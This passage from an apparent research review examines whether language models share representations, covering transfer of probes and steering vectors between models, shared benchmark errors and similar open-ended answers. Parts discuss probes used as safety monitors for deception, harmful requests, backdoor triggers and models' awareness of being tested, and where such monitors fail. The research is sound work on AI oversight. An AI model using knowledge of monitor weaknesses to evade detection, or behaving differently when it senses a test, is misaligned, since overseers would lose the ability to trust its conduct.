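The trend persisted in Pythia, where the original score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead of taking a maximum, the trend kept the same direction in all four families after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their evidence doesn't establish global convergence either. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to show a significant trend. The results also depended heavily on whether they clipped extreme values in the data. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA was 0.70 with clipping, which Huh and colleagues had used, but −1.00 without it. The trend in nearest-neighbour overlap also reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92. Trends this sensitive to data preparation are weak support for any claim about whether models are converging, including the claim about neighbourhoods.

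In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why models might agree on neighbours but not on distances. They treat a representation as roughly a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the thing represented. A cat and a dog share attributes such as being an animal and a pet, so any good model places them close together, but models weight the attributes differently, so the exact distance varies. They prove that if noise and interference between attributes are small enough, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which things are neighbours.

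### Untrained networks

Shuffling shows what two models would score if their representations were unrelated, but not how much of their similarity requires training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained, randomly initialised versions. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. They infer that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design, and that training makes their representations less alike.

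Chance could inflate the CKA figures, but it can't explain the whole result. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained networks than for trained ones, at 0.592 compared with 0.435, and with five neighbours among 800 problems, chance would give less than 0.01. Using shuffled data to correct for chance would therefore barely reduce this overlap. Untrained networks probably overlap because their vectors still depend on the input. Two problems with many words in common produce similar vectors under almost any random weights, so different networks will place them close together.

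Architecture can thus make two models look alike without any shared training data, at least when both receive the same text. But this doesn't show that architecture explains the similarity of trained models. The same similarity score may reflect agreement about which problems have similar wording in untrained networks and about which have similar meaning in trained ones. Architecture alone also doesn't explain why a more capable language model would match a vision model better.

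How trained networks compare with untrained ones depends on the choice of layers and measure. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for the trained models' middle layers, which is higher than the untrained average. When Shang and colleagues compared steps between concepts, untrained networks showed almost no agreement. Anyone who uses similarity as evidence of a link between two models should therefore test untrained networks, as well as the usual control models, with the same measure.

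Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If models converged because they had understood the same reality, they should be more alike on the problems they got right. This was the case for mathematics problems, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve them correctly.

### One world or one web

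Agreement between models doesn't establish what their shared representations represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an old problem from the philosophy of mind to this question. If a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but sometimes also when they see a horse in poor light, correlation alone doesn't establish that the state represents dogs rather than "dogs or dimly lit horses". Similarly, an activation that responds to text about dogs correlates both with facts about dogs and with how people write about them online, and two models could share it for either reason. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

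*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations agree but argues that they can't be converging to reality, because the probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation. This objection applies to how Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence, and leaves open whether the world's regularities cause the agreement.

An experiment could distinguish the causes by training models on different data about the same world. Huh and colleagues cite two earlier results of this kind. In one, researchers joined the early layers of a network trained on pictures of objects to the later layers of a network trained on pictures of places, with a small trained layer in between, and the combined network still performed well. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. In the other, an encoder trained on English text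 worked with a decoder trained on French, without a trained layer between them. Two such networks may have no training examples in common, so these results suggest that some similarity can arise without shared examples. They don't show how much more similarity shared examples would add.

Comparing vision and language models changes the data even more, provided that the vision model learned without captions. The broad agreement that remains probably reflects what people photograph and write about, as well as how the world is. Koepke and colleagues call it "expected from overlapping internet data". The finer agreement between language models must have some other source, which could be pages that both were trained on or simply the structure of language. Even two models trained on entirely different English books would learn many of the same regularities. Jailbreaks are usually written in ordinary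 language, so the structure of language may be more relevant to them than that of the physical world.

Bangachev and colleagues found a sign that the amount of data affects how closely models agree. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones, and the disagreement shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. Sampling error shrinks the same way, so a word 100 times as frequent would have a tenth of the error. This fits the idea that models estimate the same underlying regularities from limited samples. Two models trained on exactly the same pages would have the same sampling errors, so rare words should cause less disagreement between them. But the models also differed in training objective and starting weights, which could affect rare words more than common ones, so the pattern doesn't rule out shared training data.

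There is also more direct evidence that common data matters. According to Usama and Chang, *Causes and consequences of representational similarity in machine learning models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) found that overlap in datasets and tasks causes similarity. This doesn't contradict the results from separate datasets, because common data and a common world can both contribute. Common data can have a modest effect, at least on behaviour. In Chang and colleagues' 150 small models, sharing a data recipe made jailbreak weaknesses only slightly more alike, though different recipes may still contain similar web text.

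Huh and colleagues also raise the possibility that models become alike because AI developers have similar tastes. Developers often want systems that reason like people, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. These preferences could make models alike even if other good representations exist. Experiments that varied the training data would miss this cause unless they also varied the architecture and training recipe.

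A more decisive experiment would train several models with the same recipe under three conditions: on the same text, on separate samples from one source with duplicates removed, and on texts about the same subjects by different writers. If the structure of the world or of language makes models converge, similarity should fall only slightly from one condition to the next, and the gaps should shrink as the samples grow. If shared pages make them converge, similarity should drop as soon as the pages differ. Researchers could also plant a false association between two unrelated words in some of the texts. Models trained on those texts should then place the two words closer together, while models trained only on accurate text should not, however capable they become.

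## Probes and steering vectors moved from one model to another

If two models arrange inputs in similar patterns but use different coordinates, a tool built on one model's activations should work on the other once the coordinates are translated. Researchers have tried this with probes and steering vectors, mainly to avoid rebuilding safety monitors for every new model. Their results are also evidence about shared training, because how much translation a tool needs depends on how the two models are related.

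### Building a probe and a steering vector

Both tools start from labelled examples, such as true and false statements. The researcher runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token. The usual steering vector v is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, and it pushes the model towards true answers. The refusal direction that Ball and colleagues used is also a difference of averages.

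A probe is a list of weights w and an offset b, chosen so that the score w · h + b is high when the activation h comes from a true statement and low when it comes from a false one. Good weights account for how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose true and false statements differ on average by 2 on one coordinate, which has a variance of 16 within each group, and by 1 on another, which has a variance of 0.25. The steering vector built from these differences is (2, 1), so it points mostly along the first coordinate. A standard way to build a probe when coordinates vary independently is to divide each difference by that coordinate's variance. This gives weights of 0.125 and 4, so the probe relies almost entirely on the second coordinate.

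*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found the same split in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. It scored probes by AUC, here the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The best probes for truthfulness and for the sentiment of reviews reached 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of averages, used as a probe, reached 0.60 to 0.89. The ranking reversed for steering towards truthful answers. The best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of averages, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally.

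### Moving a direction without translation

Like a soft prompt, a direction can be used only in models of the same width, and equal width does not guarantee that it will work. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and number of layers, and the probes performed at chance. In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), truth scores computed with Vicuna 7B's probe weights had a correlation of 0.10 with Mistral 7B's own scores. Rotating the weights to align the two sets raised the correlation to 0.31.

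Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested a direction related to refusal from LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The direction worked on both English and Chinese prompts in LLaDA but had no measurable effect in Llama 3 8B. They concluded that safety representations depend on the architecture, but they describe no step that translates the direction into Llama's coordinates. Given the proof about rotated networks, a direction would probably fail without such a step even between two ordinary language models, so the result is weak evidence about diffusion models in particular.

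Probes can transfer between models that inherit the same weights. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees from the base model's, whereas unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on one set of prompts and between −0.015 and +0.053 on another.

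DeepSeek's versions had therefore kept enough of their base models' coordinates for the old probes to work, even after heavy training on another model's outputs. This supports the earlier conclusion that a match without translation suggests copied weights. Tsatsos also cites research on models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. Directions for detecting that behaviour transferred between models built on the same base model, but not between models built on different ones.

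### Fitting a linear map

To translate between models A and B, researchers feed both the same inputs and look for the matrix M and offset c that best predict B's activations from A's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + c

A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and the translated vector is M v. Scoring B's activations with A's probe requires a second map, N, in the opposite direction, which converts each activation to A's coordinates before the probe's weights, w, are applied. This amounts to using the weights Nᵀw in B.

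Suppose model B's activations are the same as model A's, except that the first coordinate is twice as large and the second is half as large. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), but the probe weights (1, 1) become (0.5, 2), because they must undo the scaling to give the same score. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, although computers store both as lists of numbers. If the two models' activations differ only by a rotation, probe weights and steering vectors change in the same way.

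Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their map on shared vocabulary instead of shared inputs. A language model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it gives higher probability to tokens whose vectors better match its final activation. Models with the same tokeniser have output vectors for the same tokens, so the researchers used 100,000 tokens to fit a matrix that turned one model's output vectors into the other's. They then translated steering vectors with this matrix, although it had not been fitted to activations. This can work because each layer adds its output to a running total, so a vector that promotes certain words at the end tends to promote them when added earlier as well.

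Researchers moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and preferring a quick reward, from Llama 3 models with one and three billion weights to the 8-billion-weight version. They then measured how likely the larger model was to choose the answer that showed the behaviour in two-choice questions. In most cases, the likelihood changed with the vector's strength much as it did with the larger model's own vector. Vectors that reduce toxic language, moved between four sizes of GPT-2, also usually worked about as well as the target model's own on 1,199 prompts known to draw out such language. These comparisons show how much of the effect remained after the move, but not how much a random vector of the same size would have achieved.

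Both models in each of these pairs come from the same family. Lee and colleagues had no information about the training data but assumed that it overlapped heavily within each family. If Meta distilled its small Llama models from larger ones, as developers often do, these vectors moved between a model and its distilled versions, and the result is even weaker evidence about unrelated models. However, models in the same family don't always have similar geometry, since the token vectors of different Gemma 2 models had a low correlation.

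Other early successes have the same limitation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved probes from a Pythia model with 70 million weights to one with 160 million, where they were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. They also moved steering vectors that change the language of the reply between two sizes of Gemma 2. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used small models to steer larger ones and proposed that a linear map with an offset links models trained on the same data. Their hypothesis assumes shared data, so the success of such a map can't by itself show whether shared data is necessary.

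### Between model families

Sadeghi and Becker provide a better test, because their three models come from different companies. They fitted maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text unrelated to truthfulness or sentiment, then moved probes and steering vectors for both concepts from each model to each of the other two. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own probe performance, measured as AUC above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUC of 0.97, keeping 85% means an AUC of about 0.90. Steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases.

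The gap between probes and steering is less certain than these ranges suggest. AUC can't exceed 1, which compresses differences between good probes. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept only 65% to 79%, though this was still more than steering kept in nine cases. Nine of the 12 results were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also predicted activations less accurately on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment than on Wikipedia, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than a difference between the models.

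Researchers building a map must also choose which layers correspond. Most match layers at the same relative depth, so that the middle of one model corresponds to the middle of the other. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead map a weighted mixture of source layers to each target layer, with weights that depend on the input. They trained maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using about 1,000 prompts, and tested them on 300 others. On average, the translated activation was closest to the target's activation for the same prompt 81% to 85% of the time, depending on the models' relative sizes, compared with 69% to 76% for the best alternative method and 0.3% for guessing.

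The learned weights mostly followed relative depth but were spread over neighbouring layers. Restricting each target layer to a single source layer made the results worse. The improvement over simpler maps was largest between models from different families, so their layers may correspond less neatly.

These accurate translations were much less useful for moving a probe. One model's probe predicted whether another model's answers to trivia questions were correct with an average AUC of 0.66 to 0.69, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 for the best alternatives. Recognising which of 300 varied prompts an activation belongs to requires only a rough idea of its subject, while judging an answer requires the translation to preserve a particular distinction. The alternatives were all ways of aligning the same trained models, so comparing them shows which map works best, but not how much of its success depends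 on what the models have learned.

### Anchors instead of a map

Bakker and Louizos avoided fitting a map at all. They chose 300 or 600 example prompts as anchors and described every activation by its angles to the model's activations for those anchors:

r(x) = (angle between h(x) and h(a₁), …, angle between h(x) and h(a_k))

Here h(x) joins the activations from every layer, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors. Each input gets k numbers whatever the model's width, and rotating the model's activations would not change them. A probe trained on these numbers in one model can be applied directly to another. Each model was tested in turn as the target, and the table gives the average AUCs. For each target, the researchers chose the source probe that had done best on the remaining models.

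| What the probe predicts | Target's own ordinary probe | Target's own anchor probe | Moved anchor probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, MMLU (two choices) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Solution will be correct, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

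Probes for the correct option may have transferred almost perfectly on MMLU, a set of exam questions, because they detect which option the model is about to choose. Probes for the model's choice transferred with AUCs above 0.98, and a model that usually answers correctly will usually choose the correct option. This would also explain the weak transfer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the failures were concentrated in Llama 3.2 3B, the least accurate model on those questions. However, a probe trained on that model itself worked well.

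Transfer can fail even when the target model clearly has the information. Transferred probes that predict whether a mathematical solution will be correct scored 0.524 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, barely above chance, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.785. Probes for the correct option scored 0.944 when transferred to the same model. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models learned different things, and one probe's success is a poor guide to how another will transfer.

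Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used 48 anchors to move a deception probe among three small models (Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B), with an average AUC of 0.933. However, the role-play prompts used to make the models lie were longer than the honest prompts. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The padding affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so the test can't show whether its earlier score depended on prompt length. Transfer fell less when the lies came from a bluffing game instead of role-play, averaging 0.821 across families.

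If a text-only classifier does as well as a probe, the probe may be detecting only wording, which any two models would represent. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) made this comparison for published truth probes that had transferred between datasets on Llama 2. In one case, the text-only classifier scored 0.50 while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99, so wording did not explain the probes' scores. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests beat the best text-only classifier by less, with margins of 0.15 to 0.20 on prompts written to defeat keyword matching and 0.03 to 0.20 on other prompts.

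The evidence is weaker for awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could tell tests from ordinary use in all six open models examined, and that post-training made the distinction sharper. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) covers 11 models, but the researchers computed a separate direction for each from 203 pairs of prompts. Finding such a direction in every model shows that they all make the distinction, but showing that they represent it in corresponding ways would require moving a direction from one model to another.

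### Could the map create the match?

A flexible enough map can make almost any two sets of activations agree. If a source model has 4,096 activations per layer and the researcher uses 1,000 inputs, a linear map can normally send them to any 1,000 target vectors exactly, even random ones. With more inputs than activations, the fit is no longer perfect, but it still looks better than it should. For unrelated activations,

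share of variation explained by chance ≈ (source activations) / (inputs)

on the inputs used for fitting. For Llama 3.1 8B and the 12,800 texts that Sadeghi and Becker used, that would be 4,096 / 12,800, or about 0.32. They reduced the risk by penalising large values in the map, and they measured its accuracy on texts left out of the fitting, where a map between unrelated activations should explain nothing. Their maps explained 0.48 to 0.70 of the variation on such Wikipedia texts. With Lee and colleagues' 100,000 tokens, the chance level even on the fitted tokens would be at most about 0.04.

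Non-linear maps are more likely to mislead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studied a related problem, the search for an algorithm's steps in a network's activations. Complex enough maps found a nearly perfect match whether or not the network could do the task, while linear maps came close only in the fully trained network. Sudakov and colleagues' map also has a non-linear part, but their results on new prompts suggest that extra freedom doesn't help by itself. When they replaced the structured map with a general-purpose network that could combine all layers and activations in any way, the replacement did worse than every other version they tried.

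Testing a map on new inputs can show whether it has memorised its examples, but not whether the match depends on anything the models learned. Untrained networks probably represent similarly worded inputs in similar ways, so a linear map might transfer a probe for alarming words between two of them quite well. The direct control would be to fit the same map between untrained versions of both models and use it to transfer a probe.

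Steering experiments need a random direction as a control. Sadeghi and Becker also built a vector that makes a model more likely to admit that it doesn't know an answer. On wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, the vector built from that model raised such admissions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, or 16%, 30% and 6% as much. Vectors moved from other models had 30% to 79% of the effect of the model's own vector, so most of them probably carried real information, but the weakest may have done no better than a random direction.

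### Translation without matching inputs

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limited what a map could learn from its examples by leaving them unpaired. The study used text encoders, which turn a passage into a single vector called an embedding. It trained a network to translate embeddings from one encoder to another without data on which vectors represented the same passage, so the network had to rely on the overall arrangement of the two sets. In one translation into an encoder called GTR, the result was closest to the right passage out of 8,192 in 99% of cases. The untranslated vectors almost never matched the right passage.

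Optimal transport, a standard method for matching two sets of points, also found almost no correct matches, although its translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with the correct ones, close to the trained network's 0.80. A method can therefore achieve high average similarity while matching almost no individual texts correctly. The trained network was flexible, but it had no pairs to memorise, so its success is good evidence that the two encoders arrange passages in similar ways. It doesn't show whether similar training text is the cause.

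Bakker and Louizos found a milder version of the same effect in language models. They hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors between models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance, and probes still kept more than 90% of their AUC.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of shared text from other causes, because each of its models was trained on a single language. The researchers mapped activations from the English model to each of the others using only a rotation, which preserves the distances between activations. They then rotated the English model's activation for one fact, such as a country's capital, and inserted it into the other model. This shifted the answer towards the inserted fact 66% to 85% of the time in the French, German, Spanish,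 Japanese and Chinese models, compared with 76% to 98% for an activation from the same model and about 50% for a shuffled control.

A simple map can carry facts between an English and a Japanese model even though they have few training documents in common, so this kind of transfer doesn't require training on the same documents. The two models may still have been trained on text about the same subjects, and similar architectures or training methods could also help. Chatbots from competing companies usually train on many of the same languages and websites, so transfer through a fitted map should succeed between them even without copying or distillation. It could become evidence of distillation only if a student's activations mapped onto its teacher's better than onto those of comparable models it had not learned from.

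## Shared errors and shared answers on ordinary prompts

Anyone can compare two chatbots by asking both the same ordinary questions. Unlike mapping activations between models, this requires no access to their internals, so it works on commercial models too. Researchers have found that models from competing companies often make the same mistakes and give similar answers to open-ended requests. As with jailbreaks, it is hard to tell how much of this agreement unrelated models would also show.

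### Why wrong answers are more informative

Two models may both name Paris as the capital of France only because that is the right answer. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so when two models choose the same wrong answer, their agreement needs another explanation.

Suppose two unrelated models each answer 80% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and otherwise pick one of the three wrong options at random. Both will be right on about 640 questions and both wrong on about 40. They will pick the same wrong option on about 13 of those 40, so they will agree on about 653 questions. If they instead picked the same wrong option on 24 of the 40, they would agree on only 11 more questions, but their rate of agreement when both are wrong would rise from 33% to 60%.

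In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They then used a regression to estimate how much a shared developer or architecture increases that agreement.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 33% | 13% |
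| Same wrong answer, observed | 60% | 42% |
| Added by a shared developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Added by a shared architecture | no data | 7.6 points |

On HELM, shared errors depended more on the models' accuracy than on whether they had the same developer. The regression predicts that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time.

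A single shared mistake is therefore weak evidence that two models are linked. On HELM, a shared mistake is only about 1.04 times as likely if the models have the same developer. On Hugging Face, it is about 1.4 times as likely if they have the same developer and architecture. That is close to the ratio of 1.3 for one shared jailbreak between copies in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

Thousands of shared mistakes can be much stronger evidence. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,000, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of them, all but about four. By comparison, two Llama models, one based on the other, agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. A general tendency to make similar mistakes can't plausibly explain such a close match. Either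 both names referred to nearly the same model, or the leaderboard's records were mixed up.

### Correcting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a score that uses all the answers but subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

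If p and q are the two models' accuracies and every question has m options, then

expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / (m − 1)

For the two models in the example, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or about 0.65. If they agreed on 75% of the questions, the score would be 0.28. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are nearly undecided between the same two options don't count as complete opposites.

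Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. On two sets of difficult questions, the more accurate groups had higher similarity scores. The researchers excluded pairs from the same developer so that distillation within a company would not create the trend. This doesn't rule out distillation between companies, which is what the GDELT Project's claim is about.

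### Hard questions, tempting options and wrong answer keys

Both measures assume that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over questions and wrong options, but real questions vary in difficulty. If the two models are unrelated but both are right 95% of the time on the same half of the questions and 65% on the other half, their average accuracy is still 80%, but Goel and colleagues' score would be 0.09 instead of 0. The researchers found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain their trend.

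Tempting options could have a larger effect, because people who write tests often include a wrong answer that looks right. If one such option attracts three quarters of all errors and the other two split the rest equally, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the average on HELM.

Wrong answer keys create a similar problem, because two models that both give the true answer will then appear to share an error. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong and the models are otherwise unrelated. The apparent agreement on errors is 35% if the models are truly right 60% of the time, 46% if they are right 80% of the time and 87% if they are right 95% of the time. Better models seem to share more errors because the faulty questions make up more of their apparent errors. This probably explains little of Goel and colleagues' trend,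 since Llama 3.1 70B, one of the more capable models, scored only 51% on one of their question sets. It also can't easily account for the 60% agreement on HELM, since about 8% of the keys would have to be wrong at 80% accuracy.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a correction for difficulty. They used a standard model from educational testing:

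P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here Φ converts any number into a probability, d measures how easy the item is, and a measures how strongly success depends on ability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so d also captures how tempting a wrong option is. With this correction, most of the excess agreement between models shrank, and some became slightly negative.

However, the correction can also remove agreement that comes from shared training. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, almost no excess agreement remained, because the correction counted any question that all of them missed as hard. The excess returned as they added models from other companies. They also prove that with enough adjustable properties per question, such a correction can explain any pattern of agreement. A model of difficulty fitted only to similar chatbots therefore can't show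 whether a question is hard in itself or because of how all of them were trained.

The Hugging Face models provided clearer evidence of shared training. When the analysis allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These corresponded more closely to the models' contributors, families and development methods, and did not correspond to overall accuracy or subject. This fits the earlier result from the 150 small models, where removing the effects of general attack strength and request difficulty made related models easier to recognise.

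Another way to test whether difficulty explains shared errors is to include a very different model. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that large language models tended to misclassify the same documents, while RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, made different errors. If the documents were hard for every model, RoBERTa should have failed on them too. But researchers usually train RoBERTa on human labels for the task, so it may have learned the labellers' habits, and the contrast can't be attributed to pretraining data alone.

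Newer models still tend to fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. In a smaller set of 15 models, the average correlation between errors on a mixture of subjects was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families. These small gaps again suggest that most of the agreement doesn't depend on having the same developer.

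Question format also affects these results. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, every model failed on 10 of them, although at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly in multiple-choice form. Guessing probably explains part of this difference. Models that all fail a question also don't necessarily give the same wrong answer, and a problem that 67 models of very different ability all miss may have a wrong answer key.

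Correlated forecast errors can be especially misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If the error is the forecast minus the outcome, a surprising event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. If each event has a true probability of 0.5 and two unrelated forecasters misjudge it by independent amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86. The human figures are comparable only if people answered similar questions and the researchers calculated their errors the same way.

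### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so models have more room to differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They turned the answers into vectors and measured their cosine similarity. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o at 0.81. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, these two models used some of the same phrases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but they leave the question open.

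These scores look high partly because they were compared with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which were 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between answers that used different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study.

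Some of the effect remained in this stricter comparison. In the original data, 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. However, the 61% comes from a test of how much each model repeats itself, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining similarity is between models.

The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues gave this request to 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The share was 90.2% among 43 of the original study's models. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models could have learned the comparison from almost any large collection of text. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

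Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the responses. This doesn't show that the models learned from one another. They could also agree because each model learns from the writing of millions of people and may then favour the most common answer, while each person draws on their own experience.

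### Telling models apart by their text

Models often give similar answers, but their writing is easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), then tested it on new answers. They also trained and tested a separate classifier on each of several altered versions of the answers.

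| Text given to the classifier | Correct identifications (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| Summarised by another model | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone was enough to identify the model behind most answers. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". But classifiers trained on paraphrases and translations still did well, so the models also differ in content, such as how much detail they provide.

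The two kinds of result are compatible because they measure different things. A classifier can identify a model from a few consistent features of its style, even if the main idea of every answer is the same. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave answers with a similarity of 0.81 in Jiang and colleagues' study. They were the hardest pair for Sun and colleagues' classifier, but it still told them apart 97.2% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, an answer is just a letter, so style hardly matters.

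### Pretraining or post-training?

Style seems to come largely from post-training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They also fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another copy on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. Pretraining may also leave a style, since a classifier told four base models apart with 87.3% accuracy.

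Models may get their shared errors from similar pretraining data and their distinct styles from post-training. To test this hypothesis, researchers could repeat Sun and colleagues' two experiments but compare errors instead of style. If it is right, Llama and Gemma should still make different errors after training on the same dialogues, and the two versions of Qwen should still make the same errors as each other. However, Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar errors was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training also affects shared errors.

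Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes answers to open-ended prompts alike. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify convergence on an answer but not introduce it, and that prompting alone could make base models converge similarly. They conclude that models probably learn this tendency in pretraining. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes it to post-training instead. Sets of ten answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into 9.26 groups on average, compared with 3.58 for the post-trained version. The paper grouped answers by shared word pairs, so answers with the same meaning but different wording could count as different.

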